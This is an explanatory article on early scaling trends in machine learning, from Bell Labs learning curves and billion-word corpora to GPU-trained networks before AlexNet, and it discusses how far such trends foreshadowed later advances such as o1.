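# Early scaling trends that foreshadowed major AI advances, from learning curves before AlexNet to test-time compute

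## What a scaling trend is and when it counts as a prediction

A scaling trend is a measured relation between an input that developers can increase, such as training data or computing power, and how well an AI system performs. Two advances are the standard examples of why such relations matter. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million adjustable values that won the leading image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. Before AlexNet, researchers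 had published measurements showing that classifiers kept improving with more data and bigger networks. Before o1, they had published measurements showing that game-playing programs and language models kept improving with more search or more attempts at an answer. Whether those measurements amounted to predictions depends on what researchers measured and when.

### Error, size and computation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the outputs come closer to the right ones. The training error is the share of those examples that the network still gets wrong. It can be misleadingly low because the network may have memorised the answers, so researchers hold some examples back and count the mistakes on those to get the test error. Test error is the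 measure that matters for almost everything below. For language models the usual measure is the loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the word that actually came next.

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples. Each point comes from a separate training run on a different amount of data. Many people also use the name for a plot of error during a single run, which *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) calls a training curve to avoid confusion. The difference matters less for large language models, which mostly see each piece of text only once. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) points out that the data used so far, the number of training steps and the computation then grow in proportion if the network's size stays fixed, so one curve can show how error changes with all three.

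Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the number the finished system uses to answer one question or make one move in a game. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running it takes about two. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train. Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about two trillion, or 60 million times fewer. If the same model first writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes ten times as many operations, with no change to the parameters. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares extra training to giving an employee more years of education, and extra test-time compute to giving the employee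 more hours for each task. Developers likewise pay for training once, but pay for test-time compute on every question.

### The power law and its floor

The formula that best summarises most learning curves is short:

error = a + b·n^(−α)

Here n is the number of training examples and a is the error floor, the error that remains however large n gets. The constant b sets the height of the curve above the floor, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls. The part above the floor, b·n^(−α), is the reducible error. It follows a power law, so multiplying n by a fixed factor always multiplies the reducible error by a fixed factor.

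In 1993 Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, used this form at AT&T Bell Laboratories for programs that classified handwritten digits. They paired it with a mirror image for the training error, which starts low because a small training set is easy to fit, and rises towards the same floor, a. In the simplest version the training error is a − b·n^(−α). Adding the two errors gives 2a, and subtracting the training error from the test error gives 2b·n^(−α), which is a straight line of slope −α on logarithmic axes. A researcher can therefore estimate the floor from modest training sets, while the test error is still well above it.

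Part of the floor may come from the task itself, because two categories overlap or people have mislabelled some of the examples. But a floor can also come from an input that the experimenters held fixed, such as network size. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained speech-recognition networks of several sizes on growing amounts of audio. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours, one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours, and much larger ones kept improving well beyond that. Someone who had tested only the smallest network could have wrongly concluded that more audio was useless.

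The larger α is, the faster the reducible error falls as data grows. If α = 0.3, each tenfold increase in data halves the reducible error, because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half. If the floor is 5% and a system trained on 10,000 examples has an error rate of 25%, then 20 points are reducible. The table shows this system's error as its training data grows and, for contrast, the error of a system that improves by a constant ten points at every step.

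| Training examples | Reducible error, power law | Total error, power law | Total error, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 million | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 million | 2.5% | 7.5% | −5% (impossible) |

An exponent of 0.3 is realistic. Hestness and colleagues measured 0.299 for speech and 0.309 for image classification when only the network's first guess counted. Other tasks had much lower exponents, about 0.128 for translation and 0.066 for language models that predict the next word. Halving the reducible error takes ten times the data at an exponent of 0.3 and more than 35,000 times at 0.066. These comparisons are rough, because the exponent also depends on how error is measured. The same image networks gave 0.488 when an image counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses. Changing the network's design or the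 training procedure mostly affected b rather than α.

These exponents are smaller than simple theory suggests. If a model has a fixed number of parameters and far more data than parameters, the error in its estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so α is 1/2 or 1, depending on how one measures error. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter looked for the simplest learner that does worse than this. His learner stores every labelled item it has seen, answers correctly when an item recurs and fails on every new one, so its error equals the chance that the next item is new. Many kinds of data, including words, have a few very common items and many increasingly rare ones. If the item of rank i appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+s)), for some positive s, the error falls as n^(−s/(1+s)). An exponent of 0.3 corresponds to an s of about 0.43. Unlike a deep network, this learner cannot generalise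 at all, but it offers a plausible explanation for slow power laws, which is that most of each new batch repeats what the learner has already stored, and what remains to learn keeps getting rarer.

The last column of the table shows a log-linear relation, in which each tenfold increase of the input adds the same amount to the score:

score = c + d·log₁₀(n)

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, reported this shape in computer vision. They trained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million labelled images from an internal Google collection, then adapted each one to detecting objects in other pictures, and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images. OpenAI's chart for o1 has a logarithmic axis for compute as well, and the points climb it steadily. On such a chart a straight line looks like healthy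 progress, but it means that equal gains cost ten times more each time. (Strictly, as Forethought notes, this is a linear-log chart, and "log-linear" belongs to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis. The looser usage has stuck.)

A log-linear relation cannot hold indefinitely if the score has a maximum. Forethought describes the usual result as an S-curve, which is close to straight between about 20% and 80% of the maximum and flatter at both ends. Viering and Loog make the same objection to the vision result and see little reason to believe that the underlying relation was logarithmic. They are probably right, but the data could hardly have settled the question, because the image sets of Sun and colleagues differed in size by a factor of 30 at most. Over that range, a shallow power law is nearly indistinguishable from a log-linear relation. With an exponent of 0.066, for example, each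 tenfold increase in data yields 86% of the gain from the previous one. The choice of curve matters much more for predictions beyond the measured range than within it.

### Two meanings of "pretraining"

The meaning of "pretraining" changed while most of the early measurements were appearing. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) used it for a way of choosing the starting values of a deep network's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, and in the deep networks of the time it tended to fail without a good starting point. Hinton and Salakhutdinov therefore trained the layers one at a time on unlabelled data, each as a small network, before joining them and training the whole network. This method is called layer-wise pretraining, and its purpose was to get deep networks to train at all.

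By 2017 the meaning of "pre-training" had changed, and Sun and colleagues used the term for ordinary training on a huge set of labelled images before further training on a smaller set for the task at hand. From about 2018 researchers working on language used it in its present sense of training a large model on broad data, usually by predicting text, before adapting the model to particular tasks. The adaptation typically uses less than 1% as much data as the pre-training.

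So a 2008 result about whether pretraining helped concerns starting values, and has almost no bearing on whether a language model improves with more text. OpenAI's chart for o1 is also easy to misread. One of its two panels plots accuracy against "train-time compute", which, as Ord explains in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, went into reinforcement learning. In this separate stage, which comes after pretraining on text, the model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

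### Conditions for an early sign

A scaling trend counts as an early sign of an advance if someone published it before the advance, it measured the effect of an input that developers could still increase, and the advance came from increasing that input.

The condition on dates excludes some of the best-known evidence. OpenAI published its chart when it announced o1, so however smooth the points are, the chart cannot be an early sign of o1, though it may be one of later reasoning models. Any early sign of o1 has to come from older work on search and repeated sampling.

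An input can stop being useful because nobody can get more of it, or because the system has come close to its floor. Researchers can also leave an input unchanged for years despite plenty of room to increase it. Sun and colleagues noted that vision researchers in 2017 were still training on the roughly one million ImageNet images available since about 2011, although networks and processors had grown a great deal. The condition also requires measuring the input's effect at several sizes, with the rest of the set-up held constant or retuned in the same way each time. Comparing last year's system with this year's is not enough, because the two usually differ in many ways.

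The hardest condition to establish is that the advance came from the larger input. AlexNet had a large labelled data set, a big network and fast graphics processors, but it also used a type of artificial neuron that sped up training and a technique to reduce memorisation. OpenAI attributes o1's advance to reinforcement learning as well as longer thinking. Almost no advance comes from a larger input alone, so this condition is a matter of degree, and people can disagree about how far it holds.

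People can call a curve an "early sign", or dispute that it was one, only in hindsight. When the curve appears, a reader can check its date and ask whether the input has room to grow, but can't know whether a later breakthrough will come from increasing it. At that point the reader has a scaling trend and perhaps an extrapolation, which estimates the error at an input larger than any yet measured. The prediction is the extrapolation, not the trend. Cortes and colleagues made one when they estimated a network's error after training on 60,000 digits from its results on smaller training sets, before deciding whether to do the full training run, which would take three weeks of computer time. Extrapolations can be badly wrong, and Viering and Loog call the power law only "a good candidate" for the shape of a learning curve.

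A precursor is an earlier system that used the same method as a later success, whether or not anyone measured how it scaled. LeNet, a network for reading handwritten digits that a Bell Laboratories group published in 1990, is a precursor of AlexNet because both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across every part of an image. LeNet's success showed that the method worked on digits but gave no indication of what a thousand times more computation would do. The curves that Cortes and colleagues drew for LeNet and an enlarged version of it did give some evidence about scaling, at least for training data, so LeNet is both a precursor and the subject of a scaling trend.

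Some forecasts also include no measurement of performance. A researcher who insisted in 2000 that much bigger networks would one day recognise objects as well as people do may have been right, but a sceptic had nothing to check. Forecasts based on the falling price of computation include a measurement of how fast the input is growing, but not of how much that growth will improve performance. A scaling trend relates error to data or compute but contains no dates, so predicting when error will fall also requires the growth rate of the input. For example, if α is 0.3 and data sets grow tenfold every five years, the reducible error halves every five years.

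## Error that kept falling with more training data, 1993 to 2009

The Bell Laboratories group had a practical reason for studying learning curves. It had more designs for classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) than it could afford to train, and a few full training runs could use up all the available computer time. The obvious shortcut was to train every design on 10,000 examples and keep the best one. But Cortes and colleagues warned that the best design at 10,000 examples might not be the best at 60,000. They wanted to know where each curve was heading, and their method for finding out has four steps:

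1. Train the classifier on several subsets of moderate size, and record the training error and the test error each time.
2. Plot the sum and the difference of the two errors against the number of examples, with both axes logarithmic.
3. Draw a straight line through each set of points, and read off the floor a, the exponent α and the constant b.
4. Use the power law to calculate the test error for the full database.

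Suppose a classifier gets 14% of test examples and 6% of training examples wrong after training on 1,000 examples, and 12% and 8% after training on 4,000. The two errors average 10% both times, so the floor is 10%. The gap between them halves from 8 points to 4 when the data quadruples, so the exponent is 1/2. With 64,000 examples, the gap should be 1 point and the test error 10.5%. Someone who saw only the test error fall from 14% to 12% couldn't tell whether it would level off near 10% or keep falling to 5%.

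The method worked very well on simple linear classifiers, where errors measured on at most 2,560 examples were enough to predict the curve out to about 15,000. Linear classifiers are too weak for most real tasks, so LeNet was the more interesting test. The group had built a larger version with additional feature maps, so more filters scanned each image. Training on 12,000 digits made it obvious that the larger network would beat the old one on the full 60,000, but not by how much. From three data points, Cortes and colleagues predicted that its test error would be less than half the old network's. They judged this worth three weeks of computer time, and the measured error after the full run was close to their prediction.

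This was a single case, though, and going from 12,000 digits to 60,000 is only a factor of five. Cortes and colleagues also noticed that tasks with a higher error floor had smaller exponents, meaning that extra data helped more slowly on harder tasks. Their theory did not explain this pattern. The exponents agreed with a theoretical range of 1/2 to 1 and were higher than most of those that Hestness and colleagues later found for deep networks.

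### A billion words for a grammar checker

Eight years later, Michele Banko and Eric Brill at Microsoft tried a much larger increase in training data. They wanted a better grammar checker, and before spending time on new algorithms or more sophisticated descriptions of each sentence, they checked how existing algorithms would perform with far more text. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) reported the result.

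The task was to fill in a hidden word in a sentence by choosing between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". Well-edited text already contains the right word, so every occurrence is a correctly labelled example without anyone having to label it. This supply of labels, which most language tasks lack, let Banko and Brill run an experiment that others could not.

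Researchers at the time typically trained on a million words or less and seemed to have little reason to use more. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (2001), Banko and Brill plotted accuracy for training sets of 100,000 to a million words, and the curve appeared to be levelling off. Earlier curves for parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, had looked much the same. This was probably due in part to the linear horizontal axis, on which a log-linear curve always flattens.

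Banko and Brill then collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They tested on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and used no text from that newspaper for training. They compared four simple learning algorithms. Winnow and the perceptron adjusted a weight for each clue in the surrounding words, naive Bayes combined the clues as if they were independent, and a memory-based learner looked up only the word before and the word after. Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, the accuracy of all four was still rising log-linearly at a billion words.

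The differences between algorithms were small compared with the effect of data. In the companion paper, which used a slightly different group of learners, the worst learner trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. The learners also ranked differently at a billion words than at a million. Combining several learners by voting, a popular way to raise accuracy, helped on small training sets but added little beyond a million words and lowered accuracy on the largest sets. With more data, the learners increasingly made the same mistakes, so combining them helped less.

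For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% with a million labelled words to 98.8% with a billion, cutting errors to about a third. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, cutting errors to a little over half. If these errors followed a power law with no floor, the exponents would be about 0.16 and 0.09. These estimates are rough because each uses only two endpoints, but they are similar to those Hestness and colleagues measured for translation and language modelling in 2017, using entirely different methods.

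### When the extra labels came from the program itself

Few tasks have free labels, so Banko and Brill also tried generating labels automatically. They trained ten naive Bayes classifiers on random resamplings of a correctly labelled million-word set, then ran all ten on the rest of the text. Whenever all ten gave the same answer, Banko and Brill used it as a label, and they retrained the classifiers on the enlarged set. The table shows the resulting test accuracy.

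| Training text | "then" / "than" | "among" / "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correctly labelled | 96.24% | 81.83% |
| plus 5 million words, self-labelled | 95.88% | 83.13% |
| plus 10 million words, self-labelled | 96.20% | 83.35% |
| plus 100 million words, self-labelled | 97.15% | 82.70% |
| plus 500 million words, self-labelled | 95.88% | 82.48% |
| 1 billion words, correctly labelled | 98.78% | 90.21% |

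Self-labelling raised accuracy up to a point, then lowered it. At its best, it gave about a third of the improvement from a billion correct labels for "then" and "than", and less than a fifth for "among" and "between". Accepting every label, even where the classifiers would have disagreed, was much worse. With 500 million words labelled that way, accuracy dropped to 76% for the first pair and 53% for the second, barely better than chance.

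Banko and Brill attributed the decline to selection bias, since the examples on which ten classifiers agree are not a representative sample of the language. Some of the unanimous labels were also wrong, with only 87% correct in a check on four common word sets. The log-linear trend therefore applied to correctly labelled words, and extrapolating it to words in general would have been too optimistic.

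Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the informative word nearby had never appeared in the training text, so more text might have helped. In another 42%, the nearby words did not show which word was correct, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", and no amount of data would help a program that considered only those words. The last 1% were errors in the newspaper. So a little under half of the remaining error was probably the minimum this kind of program could reach, though a program that could use more of the context could go lower.

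Banko and Brill also estimated the cost of a billion hand-checked labels for a task where labels were not freely available, such as marking each word as a noun, verb and so on. If an automatic tagger is right 95% of the time, and a person needs 5 seconds to confirm a tag and 15 to correct one, the average is 5.5 seconds per word. A billion words would take about 1.5 million hours, or $15 million at $10 an hour. Software that directed people only to the errors would reduce this to $2 million, and if each correction also fixed ten similar errors, to $200,000. The tools needed for this did not exist, and Banko and Brill presented the potential savings as a reason to build them.

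### Two trillion words for translation

Language modelling avoids the labelling problem altogether, because in any text the next word is the correct answer to the question of what comes next. In the 2000s the main use for this was machine translation. To translate a French sentence f, a statistical system looked for the English sentence e with the largest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor, the probability that someone would write the English sentence, came from a language model, which could train on any English text. The second factor, the probability of the French sentence given the English one, came from a translation model, which needed texts that people had already translated.

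These language models counted n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. To estimate how likely "hill" is after "king of the", a 4-gram model divides the number of times "king of the hill" occurs in its training text by the number of times "king of the" occurs. If the full sequence never occurs, the estimate is zero, which would rule out good sentences. Researchers had developed elaborate corrections for this, known as smoothing. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) introduced a cruder one called Stupid Backoff. When a sequence is missing, the system drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies its score by a fixed penalty. A related patent application by Brants and colleagues (2008) gives 0.4 as an example. The resulting scores are not proper probabilities, but they take little computation. As the training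 text grew, their quality approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing, one of the elaborate methods.

Because the method needed little computation, the group, which worked at Google, could train on up to two trillion tokens and store up to 300 billion n-grams. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe an earlier talk, in 2005, where Franz Och, a member of the group, showed a bar chart of translation accuracy rising with every increase in training text, up to more than a trillion words. One of them was in the audience and remembers that people were visibly shaken because years of their research suddenly looked irrelevant.

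The usual measure of translation quality was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) reports that Brants and colleagues found a log-linear relation between BLEU and the amount of text used to train the language model. Each doubling added about 0.5 points for news text and about 0.15 for general web text. At these rates, a gain of 1.5 points takes three doublings of news text, or eight times the data, but ten doublings of web text, or about a thousand times the data.

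One likely reason is that extra text helps most when it resembles what the system will have to translate. Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini later measured this directly in *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data* (2012), increasing the translated texts as well. A Chinese-English system trained on United Nations documents gained about 2.1 points per doubling on other United Nations documents, but only 0.6 on news and other material. Both curves were nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, and a French-English system showed no slowdown at 18 million sentence pairs. The trend was therefore quite robust, but its slope depended on the data added and the test used.

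### The case for data, and the long tail

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), three Google researchers, turned results like these into a general recommendation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They compared the Brown Corpus, a carefully prepared collection of a million English words, with a trillion-word collection that Google had built from web pages. The web collection was unannotated and full of incomplete sentences and spelling mistakes, but for speech recognition and translation its size mattered more than these flaws.

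From this experience Halevy and colleagues concluded that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less, and that memorisation is a good policy when there is enough data. They advised researchers to choose methods that could learn from unlabelled data, because there is so much more of it. They also preferred nonparametric models, which grow with the data, to models that summarise it in a fixed number of parameters. The advice about unlabelled data has held up very well, but the advice about nonparametric models has not, at least for language, where the successful models compress their training text into a fixed number of parameters.

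Critics responded within days. Some of the discussion was under a blog post by Daniel Tunkelang, also titled *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). Tunkelang quoted one complaint that the article treated adding structure to the web as wasted effort, although Google itself relied on links, a structure people had added. Peter Norvig replied that he and his coauthors had nothing against structured data, but thought it better to use the noisy data that hundreds of millions of people were already producing than to have a few researchers produce clean data.

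A commenter called Jeremy raised a more serious problem with a program discussed in the article, which removes unwanted objects from photographs by filling the gap with material from millions of other pictures. He thought this would work in front of the Eiffel Tower but hardly anywhere else, because for every place with millions of photographs there are millions of places with only a few. The same long tail of rare items produces the slow learning curves in Hutter's model. Norvig answered that the program could use pictures of other streets that looked similar.

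Norvig was right about the photographs, but this reply did not apply to n-gram models, which can fall back on a shorter sequence but cannot use a similar one. Monz describes a translation system that wrote "press statements of controversial and accused him" instead of "controversial press statements". The language model's training text, several hundred million words long, did not contain that three-word phrase. A person who had never read the phrase would still know that English adjectives usually come before nouns.

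### Why counting did not lead to modern language models

The natural way to improve an n-gram model is to make n larger, so that the model uses more of the preceding text. But the number of possible sequences grows far faster than any collection of text. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word sequences, or 100 million for every word in a trillion-word collection. Almost none of them ever occur, and most of those that do are rare. When Google released its n-gram counts in 2006, it included only five-word sequences that had appeared at least 40 times. There were about 1.1 billion of these, according to the announcement reprinted by KDnuggets (2006).

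Longer sequences also seemed to bring little benefit. *using google as language model* (2006), a post on Deniz Yuret's blog, reports a small test that used Google's counts to predict a 1,557-word text. It measured prediction in bits per word, where lower is better. The score fell from 9.31 with two-word sequences to 8.96 with three-word sequences and 8.58 with four-word sequences, but only to 8.55 with five-word sequences and 8.53 with six-word sequences. A reader could easily have concluded that words further back carry almost no information about the next one.

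That conclusion would have been wrong. Liu, Min and colleagues tested it in *Infini-gram* (2024) with much more text and a model that can use a context of any length. To predict each token, the model finds the longest stretch of text immediately before it that also occurs in the training data, and checks which token followed it there. Trained on 360 billion tokens, this model correctly predicted 47% of the next tokens in human-written text, compared with 29% for an ordinary 5-gram model trained on the same data. Its accuracy was above 75% when the matching sequence was at least 16 tokens long, counting the token to be predicted.

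So the longer context was useful, but the standard technique could not use it. A table of all the 5-grams in 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, and the size grows almost exponentially with sequence length. Liu and colleagues avoided the tables by storing a sorted list of positions in the text, which took about 10 terabytes for the same collection and allowed sequences of any length. Even this model only finds exact matches. It is good at completing names and common phrases but poor at recalling facts, and like Monz's translation system, it has difficulty with sentences that nobody has written before.

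Cost was another obstacle. Saphra and colleagues argue that the rapid gains around 2005 came from researchers catching up with computing power that had been available for some time. After that, each doubling of the data meant paying for twice the hardware or waiting for prices to halve, and well-funded groups looked for quicker gains elsewhere.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had already published a way around the exact-match problem in 2003. Their neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so it can treat words with similar numbers in similar ways. Another group built it into a translation system in 2006, but according to Saphra and colleagues, the idea only began to catch on almost a decade later, when graphics processors had made neural networks much cheaper to train. Neural systems then took over the annual translation contests within about two years, and Google Translate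 switched to them in 2016.

The amount of text contributed much less to this change than the curves of the 2000s might suggest. Saphra and colleagues point out that the two trillion tokens used in 2007 are comparable to the training data of large language models in 2023. Brants and colleagues had found a real scaling trend, and they were right that more text would keep helping. But the trend is a weak early sign of modern language models, because the later advance came mainly from a different kind of model, trained with far more computation on a similar amount of text.

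## Bigger neural networks on graphics processors before AlexNet

A graphics processor is a chip designed for video games, which have to compute the colours of many parts of the screen at once. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores and mostly does one step after another, whereas a graphics processor has hundreds of simpler cores that work in parallel. This suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each requires a million multiplications per example, and the neurons' outputs can all be computed at the same time because none depends on another.

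Between 2009 and 2012, several groups used graphics processors or large clusters to train much bigger networks than before. Their results are the closest thing to an early sign of AlexNet. But many deep-network researchers credited their recent progress to layer-wise pretraining, a training method that AlexNet did not use.

### What layer-wise pretraining did

Training normally starts from random parameter values. The standard method, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the correct label and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. With the neurons used at the time, these corrections shrank at every layer they passed through, so the first layers of a deep network barely learned. In 2006, Hinton and others introduced a method that first trained the layers one at a time without labels. Each new layer learned the main patterns in the outputs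 of the layer below, and backpropagation then trained the whole network on labelled examples.

Nobody was sure why unsupervised pretraining worked. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues investigated this in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), mainly using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained each kind of network from up to 400 random starting points, with and without pretraining. Without pretraining, the error rose once a network had more than two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and networks with five could not be trained properly. With pretraining, the error fell steadily up to four hidden layers and rose at five. For networks with two hidden layers, pretraining reduced the average test error from 1.77% to 1.37%.

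Erhan and colleagues favoured the explanation that pretraining acted as a regulariser, meaning that it steered the network away from solutions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. The alternative was that it helped the network fit the training examples. Among networks that fitted the training data equally well, the pretrained ones did better on the test. Pretraining also helped networks with wide layers and harmed those with narrow layers, as a regulariser should, because a small network has little capacity for memorising. Random starting values with the same spread as the pretrained ones gave an error of 1.69%, barely better than ordinary random values, so the size of the starting values did not explain the benefit.

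Most regularisers matter less as the training set grows. Erhan and colleagues argued that pretraining was an exception, because the earliest training steps largely determine which solution a network reaches, however many labelled examples follow. So someone planning a very large network in 2010 had a published reason to expect it would still need pretraining.

### Seventy times faster on a graphics card

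Pretraining was slow, and the networks that used it were small. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) listed four recent examples with 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters and wanted to train one with 100 million. Spreading the work over many ordinary computers was difficult because training is a long series of small updates, each dependent on the one before. A graphics processor can instead divide up the arithmetic within a single update.

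The main difficulty was moving data on and off the card. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and the card spent only 0.5% of that time calculating. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the parameters on the card and sent the training examples in large batches. The table shows how long one layer took to process a million examples on a desktop computer's two-core processor and on its 240-core graphics card.

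| Parameters | Two-core processor | Graphics processor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 times |

The graphics processor's speed-up grew with the size of the layer, because large matrices keep more of its cores busy. From the smallest layer to the largest, the number of parameters rose 76-fold, while training time rose about 250-fold on the ordinary processor but only 45-fold on the graphics processor. Training the largest layer on ten million examples would have taken two weeks on the ordinary processor and five hours on the graphics processor.

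Andrew Ng, who led the Stanford group, coauthored several of the papers that made the early case for scale, including this one. Raina and colleagues cited the learning curves of Banko and Brill and of Brants and colleagues, where simple language models beat newer, more complex ones only because they could be trained on far more text. The result of comparing two methods can therefore depend more on how much data each can handle than on which is better. They suggested that deep networks might likewise improve a great deal with more parameters or examples, and that small experiments would not reveal this.

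They were right, but their evidence was thin. They measured only training time and did not test whether a network with 100 million parameters was more accurate than one with 3 million. They showed that developers could increase one input, the number of parameters, and still train quickly, but they did not establish a scaling trend.

Few people were interested in using graphics processors this way. Until 2007, programmers had to express non-graphics calculations as drawing operations. Nvidia, which makes the chips, then released CUDA, a programming platform that removed this need. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto was an exception. In 2009 it used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him.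 He told about a thousand machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, and the company refused.

### Plain networks on handwritten digits

A group at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, was the first to publish error rates for a range of large networks trained on a graphics processor. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks needed pretraining or just more training time than anyone had given them. They used ordinary backpropagation to train simple networks from random initial weights, with every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer.

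Networks with millions of parameters can easily memorise 60,000 digits. The group prevented this by applying new distortions to every training image before each pass, using small rotations, stretches and wobbles that imitate the movements of a hand. The same image hardly ever appeared twice, so the supply of labelled examples was in effect unlimited. The table gives the results on MNIST.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Test error | Training time |
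|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| nine layers of 1,000 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The best earlier results were 0.39%, from a convolutional network with layer-wise pretraining, and 0.40%, from one without. The graphics processor trained the networks about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, so the best plain network would have taken roughly half a year to train on an ordinary processor.

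The error falls at every step in the first four rows, which is a real but rough scaling trend. A power law with no floor would have an exponent of about 0.15, so doubling the parameters would remove about a tenth of the errors. But the test set has only 10,000 images, and neighbouring rows differ by just three to six mistakes. The new record was 35 mistakes and the old one was 39, a difference that could easily be luck. The number of layers also rose with the number of parameters, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The last row suggests that the network's shape matters too, since that network made more mistakes than a smaller one with wider layers.

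The last row also weakens the case for pretraining the most. Erhan and colleagues had been unable to train five hidden layers from random values, but Cireşan and colleagues trained nine. Much of the difference probably came from longer training and more data. In the main MNIST experiments, Erhan's group trained its networks for 50 passes through the labelled images, without distortions. Cireşan's group reported more than 10¹⁵ parameter updates per network. For its largest network, that means at least 80 million images, or over 1,300 passes.

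Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". They added that the method was not limited to handwriting and held great promise for other images. In 2011 the same group moved to convolutional networks, which ran about 60 times as fast on a graphics processor as on an ordinary processor. These networks won four image-recognition competitions between May 2011 and September 2012. They are the closest precursor of AlexNet, whose developers described their design as somewhat similar.

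### The number of features

Ng's group had also found a trend, in a system with only one layer of learned features. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) built such a layer with each of four standard algorithms for learning features from unlabelled images. The simplest was k-means clustering. The program cuts patches of six by six pixels out of the training images, k-means sorts them into groups of similar patches, and the centre of each group becomes a feature. To describe a new picture, the program slides a six-by-six window across it and records which centres each patch is unusually close to. It adds up these values within each quarter of the picture and passes the totals to a linear classifier.

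The test was CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten categories. Accuracy generally rose for all four algorithms as the number of features increased from 100 to 1,600. K-means did best, reaching 77.9% with 1,600 features and 79.6% with 4,000. The latter beat every previously published result, including 78.9% for a two-layer network by Alex Krizhevsky, later the AlexNet paper's lead author, and 71.0% for a three-layer network. Moving the window two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points, similar to the difference between some of the algorithms.

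This experiment was unusually clean for its time because the researchers changed only the number of features, by a factor of 16 for most of the algorithms. They concluded that size could matter more than the choice of algorithm or the depth of the network. Coates and Ng (2011), in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, likewise attributed the high scores of recent systems to very large numbers of features in each layer. However, further gains already required many more features. Going from 1,600 features to 4,000 reduced the error only from 22.1% to 20.4%.

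Some readers took the result as bad news for deep learning. A computer-vision blogger's December 2010 post, *NIPS 2010* (2010), discussed an early version of the paper under the heading "The Deep Learning Killer" and described it as a sanity check that deep methods had failed. Honglak Lee, a co-author of the paper, agreed that it was a blow and said that deep learning should turn to larger images and more complicated data sets. The blogger was not sure that deep networks would work on larger images. A commenter replied that the result showed how well a single layer could do, but left open whether more layers could do better.

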